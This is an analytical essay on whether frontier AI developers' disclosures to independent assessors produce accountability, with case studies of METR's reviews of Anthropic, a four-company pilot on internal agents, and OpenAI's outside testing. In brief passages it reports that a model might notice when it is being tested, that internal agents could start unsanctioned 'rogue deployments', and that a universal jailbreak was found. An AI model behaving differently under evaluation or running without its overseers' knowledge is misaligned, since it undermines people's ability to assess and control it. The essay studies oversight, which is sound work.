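# Whether disclosing AI risk management practices to independent recipients produces real accountability

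## What accountability requires and what makes a recipient independent

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable of their time, now give outsiders information about how they manage severe risks, such as the use of a model in a cyberattack or the loss of human control over it. They disclose some of this information publicly and some in confidence. The recipient of a disclosure may be a regulator, an insurer, the public, or an assessor, which is an outside organisation that examines a company's systems or practices. Whether disclosure leads a developer to manage its risks better depends a good deal on who the recipient is and what the recipient is free to do.

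Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own risks, and they guard the data, logs and model access that a serious evaluation needs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies therefore largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because a full description of a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to get round them. Even strong advocates of outside scrutiny, such as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. So a few people have to examine part of the evidence in confidence, and everyone else has to rely on them. In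 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded assessors, whose staff work inside the company with access close to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues already see tensions in this arrangement over what the assessors may publish.

### From transparency to accountability

People often use "accountability" as little more than a word of praise. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may be penalized or rewarded as a result. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the institutions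 of the European Union, but his definition also fits companies fairly well. The developer is the actor, and the recipient is the forum, or at least could be.

Bovens's definition requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes, and to address a specific forum. A developer that posts a risk report on its website (its own written argument about how much risk its models pose and why) has informed people. But readers have no right to ask follow-up questions, and the company can ignore any verdict they reach. This is why Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it.

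Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the wider word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress, and because bad publicity can end a career as surely as a fine can. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens calls this two-step arrangement "diagonal" accountability. An assessor who cannot fine a developer or halt a release has to work in the same way, so much depends on whether another body acts on the assessor's findings, as parliament does in his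 example.

The political scientist Jonathan Fox observed in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) that disclosure relies on the power of shame, so it may not work on the shameless. He calls transparency "clear" when it gives reliable information about how an institution performs, and "opaque" when the information is unreliable or does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice. Accountability is "soft" when the institution only has to answer for itself, and "hard" when sanctions may follow. A developer could publish a hundred pages about its safety procedures and still be opaque in Fox's sense if nobody could tell from them whether staff followed the procedures. Even clear transparency achieves only the first step in Bovens's scheme, because the questioning, judgement and consequences require somebody else to act.

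### How a disclosure could change conduct

Research on public disclosure rules gives a rough picture of how disclosure can produce accountability. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined eight American systems that oblige organisations to publish facts about their products or practices, and described an "action cycle". Users must notice the information, consider it and act on it, and the organisations must then notice what users did and respond. In the journal version, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) concluded that the cycle works only when the information becomes part of both sides' everyday decision-making. Unlike a law that sets a standard, a disclosure law leaves the company to work out what users want, whether to change and by how much.

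Those systems give comparable facts to shoppers, investors and residents. A confidential finding about an AI model works slightly differently. The recipient has to see the problem, understand it, and report it to someone able to act. That party then has to act, and the company has to expect all of this in advance. The company's expectation probably matters most, because it can influence many decisions that no outsider ever examines. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies before it comes.

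Accountability can fail at the stage of seeing, understanding or acting on information. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to model details and demanded very short turnaround times. They also note that no validated test exists yet for some questions, which limits what evaluators can understand. They want "insufficient evidence" to be a legitimate result of an assessment, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material. As for action, *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, draws on case studies of rules that force companies to produce environmental information. It finds that these rules often fail to change behaviour, that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive the changes that do occur, and that rules with a legal mechanism behind them show the most promise. Pollution differs from AI, but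 these findings should lower confidence that concern for reputation alone will change AI developers' behaviour.

A simple decision rule makes the chain easier to reason about. Call a specific shortcoming in risk management a deficiency, and suppose the company knows that it has one. On a purely financial view the company fixes it when

C < p × r × L

where C is the cost of the fix, p is the chance that the recipient detects the deficiency, r is the chance that a detected deficiency reaches someone able to act, and L is the company's loss if that party acts. The reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement, and in particular from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974 printing), in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Splitting that chance into p and r matters for disclosure, because an assessor can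 find a problem and still be unable to tell anyone who counts.

Suppose a problem would cost a company 20 million dollars to fix. The assessor has an even chance of finding it (p = 0.5), and the company would lose 100 million if a regulator or a major customer acted on the finding. If the assessor's contract leaves only a small chance that the finding gets out (r = 0.2), the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 million. That is less than the cost of the fix, so the company leaves the problem alone. If r rises to 0.6, the expected loss becomes 30 million and the fix is worth paying for. The expected loss equals the cost of the fix when r = 0.4.

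Because the three terms multiply, strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. If r is 0.2, then even when the assessor's access is good enough to make detection certain, the expected loss is 20 million dollars. That equals the cost of the fix, so the company has no financial reason to prefer fixing the problem. A company that controls the terms of its own assessment will also sometimes find it cheaper to change those terms than to fix the problem. Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, and 5 million dollars of legal work on the assessor's contract would lower r from 0.6 to 0.2. The company would then face a total of 15 million dollars (5 million spent and 10 million in expected losses), compared with 20 million for the fix.

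The rule leaves out a lot. p and r are the company's beliefs, which may be wrong. A fix can also have value of its own, for instance if it prevents an accident that would hurt the company. If that is worth 12 million, the company in the example makes the repair even at r = 0.2, since 12 and 10 together exceed 20. Engineers may repair a fault because they see it as their job, and Bovens argues that being held to account is one way people absorb such norms. He also describes a "learning perspective", in which the main purpose of accountability is feedback. If an assessor finds something the company had missed, the company may fix it without any threat. But a company that expects to be penalised for every failing on its files has a reason not to look for failings. Heavy scrutiny can have a similar effect, and Bovens warns of a proceduralism that makes it harder for an organisation to reflect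 on its own work.

### Six tests of independence

Independence matters because the company can influence p and r. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time.

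Public audit has an older model of independence in the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, which INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, endorsed in 2007. The declaration (2019 edition) sets out what these offices need in order to audit the governments that fund them. It has eight principles, on matters from appointments to budgets, and acknowledges that no audit office meets all of the detailed provisions under them. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. For recipients of AI developers' disclosures, it depends mostly on who selects the recipient, who pays it, who sets the scope and access, who controls publication, whether the company can withdraw, and where the recipient's staff work next.

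Selection comes first because the choice of assessor can determine the result before the assessment begins. When companies can choose among assessors, assessors have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. For public auditors, INTOSAI calls for an appointment process independent of the executive, with long fixed terms so that the head of the audit office need not fear retaliation.

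The company under examination usually both chooses and pays its examiner, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, however, can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays the bill. That reviewer depends less on the firm than an examiner whose client decides whether to hire it again. An assessor who charges no fee may still rely on a developer for computing credits or free use of a model. In classifying who controls such resources, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for its duration, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can take them away.

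Scope and access affect p most directly. A recipient who can look only where the company directs will find what the company already knew. Under INTOSAI's principles, public auditors choose their own subjects and have unrestricted access to the documents they need. For assessors inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access to systems, staff and information before the review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the assessor has found something worrying. A recipient who chooses the questions also needs control over the means of answering them. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. In the twelve African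 projects they also studied, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

The contract's specific terms on publication matter more than a general promise to allow it. A redaction right lets the company remove information from a report before publication, while a veto right lets it block the report altogether. Redaction can be reasonable for security details and narrow trade secrets, but a right to remove conclusions as well is close to a veto. Public auditors decide the content and timing of their own reports. A recipient that publishes little can still score well on this criterion if it can take a finding to a body with power over the company without the company's consent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar tiered system, in which an oversight body receives the full report and the public receives a shorter statement that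 includes the limits of the assessment.

A company may still be able to end an arrangement that passes these four tests. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation to give account on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but a company can usually lift an obligation it has imposed on itself. Even without an explicit threat, this can influence recipients. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry infrastructure and feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later. A binding legal structure can reduce a company's control without ending the recipient's dependence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the money already paid in, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

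The last test is whether assessors are personally independent of the developer. INTOSAI tells audit offices to keep their staff from developing too close a relationship with the bodies they audit. This is hard in AI because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Research that Kalkar and colleagues cite describes "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, with shared networks and similar views about which risks matter. An assessor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient. But an assessor who thinks like the company's staff may also overlook a problem in good faith, and a rule about future employment would not prevent that.

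A recipient could pass all six tests and still change nothing. The tests cover p and r, but not the size of L or whether a body exists that would impose it. They also don't measure competence. An independent assessor with the wrong expertise has a low p for reasons unrelated to the company.

### What counts as a change

A developer can respond to scrutiny by changing what it says, how it works, or what it builds and releases. It might reword a risk report or publish a test result it had left out. It might assign more staff to monitoring or require a second signature before a model is used internally. Or it might delay a model, withhold it, or release it with a capability removed. Correcting a public statement helps the customers and regulators who rely on it, but it takes the least effort of these responses and is the easiest to mistake for a more substantial change.

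Fung and colleagues separate the effects of a disclosure policy from its effectiveness. A policy has effects when it observably changes behaviour, and it is effective only when that change significantly advances the policy's aim. Their example is the American requirement that manufacturers report their releases of toxic chemicals. Reported releases fell, and manufacturers did cut their overall releases. But some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others made "paper" changes in how they estimated or defined a release. An AI developer could similarly redefine a risk threshold or move a dangerous capability out of the scope of a test.

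Someone other than the company needs to check remediation, the correction of a deficiency that a recipient has found. INTOSAI expects audit offices to run their own follow-up systems, and Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to retest after a correction and look for new faults it may have introduced. Timing can also make it hard to tell whether the recipient caused a change. After a critical report, a company may announce a measure that it had already planned. A company may also repair a fault because it expects an examination, in which case the examiner finds nothing and the file contains no trace of the influence. To detect this influence, researchers need a comparison, either with similar companies outside the arrangement or with the same companies before it began.

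## METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes METR as a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The terms between the two organisations changed considerably during this period, which makes their effect easier to see.

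METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023 as it became a separate nonprofit. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, mentions support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, in October 2024, and about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have contributed in kind by giving METR access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to meter their models.

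To clear up confusion about whether it was an auditor, METR once stated that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. In Bovens's vocabulary, METR was declining to be a forum, a role that others now give it. Anthropic later used stronger language in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which introduced METR's new access by saying that the company wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions.

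### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In 2025, Anthropic wrote its first report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for duties Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the models in use that summer was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

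METR read drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, and the possibility lowered its confidence only slightly. It recommended better tracking of incidents, further tests and some filtering of training data.

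METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public report. It found them accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. This check is useful because ordinary readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a security detail or hides something embarrassing. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic therefore changed its text during the review, but readers see only the final version, so it is hard to say how much METR improved it.

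The second review, in March 2026, left a clearer record. It covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again saw an unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that the model might have noticed when Anthropic was testing it, which would make the results less informative. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

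METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A risk report should help to justify a release, but some of METR's confidence depended on the model having already been released.

On 3 March, before the review came out, Anthropic sent METR a revised report. METR reviewed both versions, told readers to rely on its review of the original, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. If METR had reviewed only the revision, the public would have seen a milder verdict, with no sign of what had been wrong in the original.

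### The February report on automated research

METR's third review, published on 8 May 2026, was more critical. It examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI systems might take over research and development. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6.

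METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it had problems with how Anthropic had framed the questions. Its earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

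METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which addressed only whether AI could fully automate research. AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do the whole job, and that speed-up could add to the danger. This possibility became the main subject of METR's work in the autumn.

METR also listed a counting error in Anthropic's summary of the survey as a significant issue. Anthropic had counted one missing response to a question as a negative response. A single answer matters more in a small survey, and METR had already criticised the sample size. Anthropic had published only a summary of the results, so a reader of the public report could hardly have caught the mistake.

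Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. But by then METR had run its own evaluations, which indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The evaluations seem to me the better reason, since a company that had automated some of its research might not announce it.

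Even when a conclusion is sound, it matters whether the argument for it is sound, because Anthropic would use the same kind of argument for its next, more capable model.

In response, Anthropic prepared changes to the report. METR wrote a second review covering them, said it expected the public version to change accordingly, and promised a further review if the final text affected its opinion. An apparently later copy of the page (METR, 2026) no longer has the sentence about an expected update, perhaps because Anthropic had published the revision by then. METR also recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

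The May review was narrower than the first in one respect. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report, even though the report relied heavily on it. Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions.

### The terms of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors. The company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

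The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in more detail in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it finds them justified, without revealing what they cover.

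Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR is present daily, as those examiners are, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation and doesn't work for a public authority.

METR had published its own principles for risk assessments a day earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cites the rights under these principles to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and to say whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. These rights limit the damage a redaction can do, because readers who know that the evidence for a finding is missing can at least treat the finding with more caution.

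Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR published its next review five days after the announcement, but under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

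Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto, but an assessor who knows that the client can block a report may soften it in advance. There is no sign that this happened here, though readers could not tell from the published review if it had, which is a good reason to remove the veto.

### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November METR published two documents. In the longer one, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They also examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports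 that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

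The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

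METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders are also least able to check this judgement. The benchmark estimate comes with an interval and a set of alternatives, but Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

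METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. This may be because METR had begun the work two months before that announcement. Either way, the November documents are not a good test of the new redaction terms. The first assessment that METR both begins and publishes under those terms will be a fairer test.

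Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason is hard for an outsider to assess. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up is dangerous too. But the method is also worth a lot of money to the company that has it, so Anthropic would have a motive to hide it even if it cared nothing about safety.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

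METR's second November document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August 2026 report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

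METR had read a private version of the August report that was worded differently from the public one, and Brinsa compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

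METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because the company's best estimate was 1.97 and it had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and no measurement of this kind is nearly that precise. METR's own estimate of a related quantity, after eleven weeks of work, had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was fairly sure it had not reached a factor of two, when the company thought it might have.

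This is probably the best example in the series of what confidential access can achieve. METR found the discrepancy because it had both versions of the report, and nobody could have found it from the public version alone. Because METR could publish its findings, the public learned of it too.

### A request from Parliament

The November assessment also reached a body with some political authority, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the omitted material, because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding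 it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking to receive the report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that reasons for keeping information from the public do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

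Byrne's distinction is a good one because a committee of MPs does not train AI models, so giving it the evidence would not directly help a competitor. Anthropic could reply that every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Even METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But that risk is a reason to handle the evidence carefully, and Anthropic did not say in its letter why a confidential arrangement would be impossible.

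The exchange resembles Bovens's "diagonal" accountability, with METR in the role of the audit office. The committee noticed METR's findings and questioned the company, but it could not examine the evidence, so it had to trust METR's findings, as the public did.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic selected METR, and the reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. A request from the trust would have made the choice of reviewer slightly more independent of the company.

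METR does better on payment. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. With $71 million in new commitments, it could presumably buy tokens if it had to. It depends on Anthropic mainly for access that it could not buy, such as a private risk report or an interview with the company's researchers.

Anthropic also kept some control over the scope of METR's reviews. The November assessment was to include a check of how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but a recipient with a firm right to the information could have finished the check.

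The October terms clearly improve the arrangements for publication. They raise r, the chance that a finding reaches someone able to act, in the decision rule from the previous section. The size of the increase depends on how Anthropic interprets the redaction categories. "Model architecture", for example, could cover a few technical details or a large part of the evidence about research progress.

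Amodei had described the commitment as unilateral, and Anthropic could presumably end it the same way, which is its weakest point. The blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He wrote in September, before the company announced the detailed terms, but removing the veto does not resolve this objection. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

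Gyges also objected to METR's personal ties to AI companies, arguing that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A conflict arose in the November assessment because one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

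His third complaint was that METR had too few people. The November assessment covered one question at one company and took about 27 person-weeks. Six embedded staff can do more, but Anthropic expects METR to look at incidents and safety practices as well as risks.

These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public, as it did in May and November. But in each of its reviews from October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. It may well have been right every time. Concluding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence, because Anthropic would have far more to lose.

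### What Anthropic changed

The best-documented changes are in Anthropic's statements. It revised its sabotage report in March, and it prepared revisions to the February report after METR criticised the evidence. Its letter to Parliament may count as well. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and in December it broadly agreed that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. The second statement gives readers a noticeably different impression, but it does not retract the first, because the two concern different measures and dates.

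There is less evidence of change in how Anthropic works. The October terms did change its practice, but the company presented them as part of Amodei's September commitments and did not attribute them to METR's findings. They also followed several weeks of news about AI agents acting outside their instructions. In May, METR had recommended better staff surveys. It used staff surveys in its autumn assessment, but this does not establish that Anthropic had redesigned them.

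No public evidence links METR's reviews to any decision about what Anthropic builds or releases, and their timing made such an effect unlikely. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR published its March review, and METR published its verdict on the 15 July models almost four months after that date. METR does evaluate some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but those evaluations are separate from its reviews of the risk reports.

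One possible exception appeared at the end of November, when the MP David Reed submitted a written question to the Foreign Office about "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister's written reply neither confirmed nor explained the pause, and neither man mentioned METR. A pause would be a far more substantial response than a corrected report, but the exchange gives no reason to credit METR with it.

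## The four-company pilot and OpenAI's outside assessors

Besides reviewing Anthropic individually, METR began a pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know how much danger came from the AI agents the companies used internally. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and it planned to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for releases. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, so an assessment tied to releases may come too late.

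### How the pilot worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to block the report.

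METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The lack of a veto was an improvement, because earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for a company's approval. METR still wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction explicitly only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims without the report noting it.

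METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the core assessment. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced its judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which probably reduced the pressure on each of them. A finding about four companies in general gives customers and regulators no reason to treat one differently from another, so the company with the weakest safeguards has little to lose.

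### What a silent exit hides

A company could read METR's private report before deciding whether to stay in the pilot. Suppose twenty companies enter an assessment on these terms, and six have a serious weakness in how they monitor their agents. If three of the six leave after seeing their private reports and everyone else stays, the public report covers seventeen companies, three of which have the weakness. Readers then see a rate of 18% instead of the true 30%, even though every sentence in the report is accurate.

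A company might also leave for an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff time, but readers would not know that it had left. Four companies finished METR's pilot. If a fifth had started and left, the terms would have kept readers from learning about it.

A company's option to leave the pilot can soften a report even if no company uses it, as can a veto like the one Anthropic held but didn't use over METR's October review. A reader commenting on METR's summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

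In METR's defence, some companies might have refused to join without the option to withdraw, and the public learns more from a pilot that four companies complete than from one that nobody enters. Publishing the list of participants at the start would solve much of the problem, because the public could then see that a company had withdrawn, even without learning why.

METR replied that it stood by its claims and conclusions despite these limits. That is fairly persuasive for the four companies in the report, since the main finding was hardly flattering to them, but it doesn't address companies missing from the report. If any left because of what METR found, the true picture is worse than the published one, and METR's warning would be too mild.

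### OpenAI's rules for outside testers

OpenAI had described its own approach a few months earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some outsiders ran their own tests on early versions of a model, others reviewed OpenAI's methods, and subject experts tried the model on tasks from their own fields. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined payment, and it said that no payment depended on the results.

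OpenAI reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. According to contract excerpts it published, confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor had produced by using that model. If an assessor found that a model was dangerous and OpenAI shelved it, the finding would stay secret unless OpenAI agreed to release it. As a result, the public would mostly read about models that OpenAI had judged fit to launch.

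Assessors could still influence OpenAI in private. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version for harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. It asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI implemented five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, but it implemented only eight of all seventeen (METR, 2025). That sixth recommendation concerned the criteria for classifying a model as high risk, and OpenAI did not tell METR what its thresholds were.

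This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything in METR's reviews of Anthropic, because METR listed what it asked for and what OpenAI did. The changes mostly concerned how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI did not implement METR's one recommendation about mitigations.

A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. OpenAI released the model, and the institute never verified the fix.

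In June 2026, METR evaluated another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it had changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone. The communications team's involvement casts some doubt on that understanding, since such a team normally looks after a company's image. METR also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

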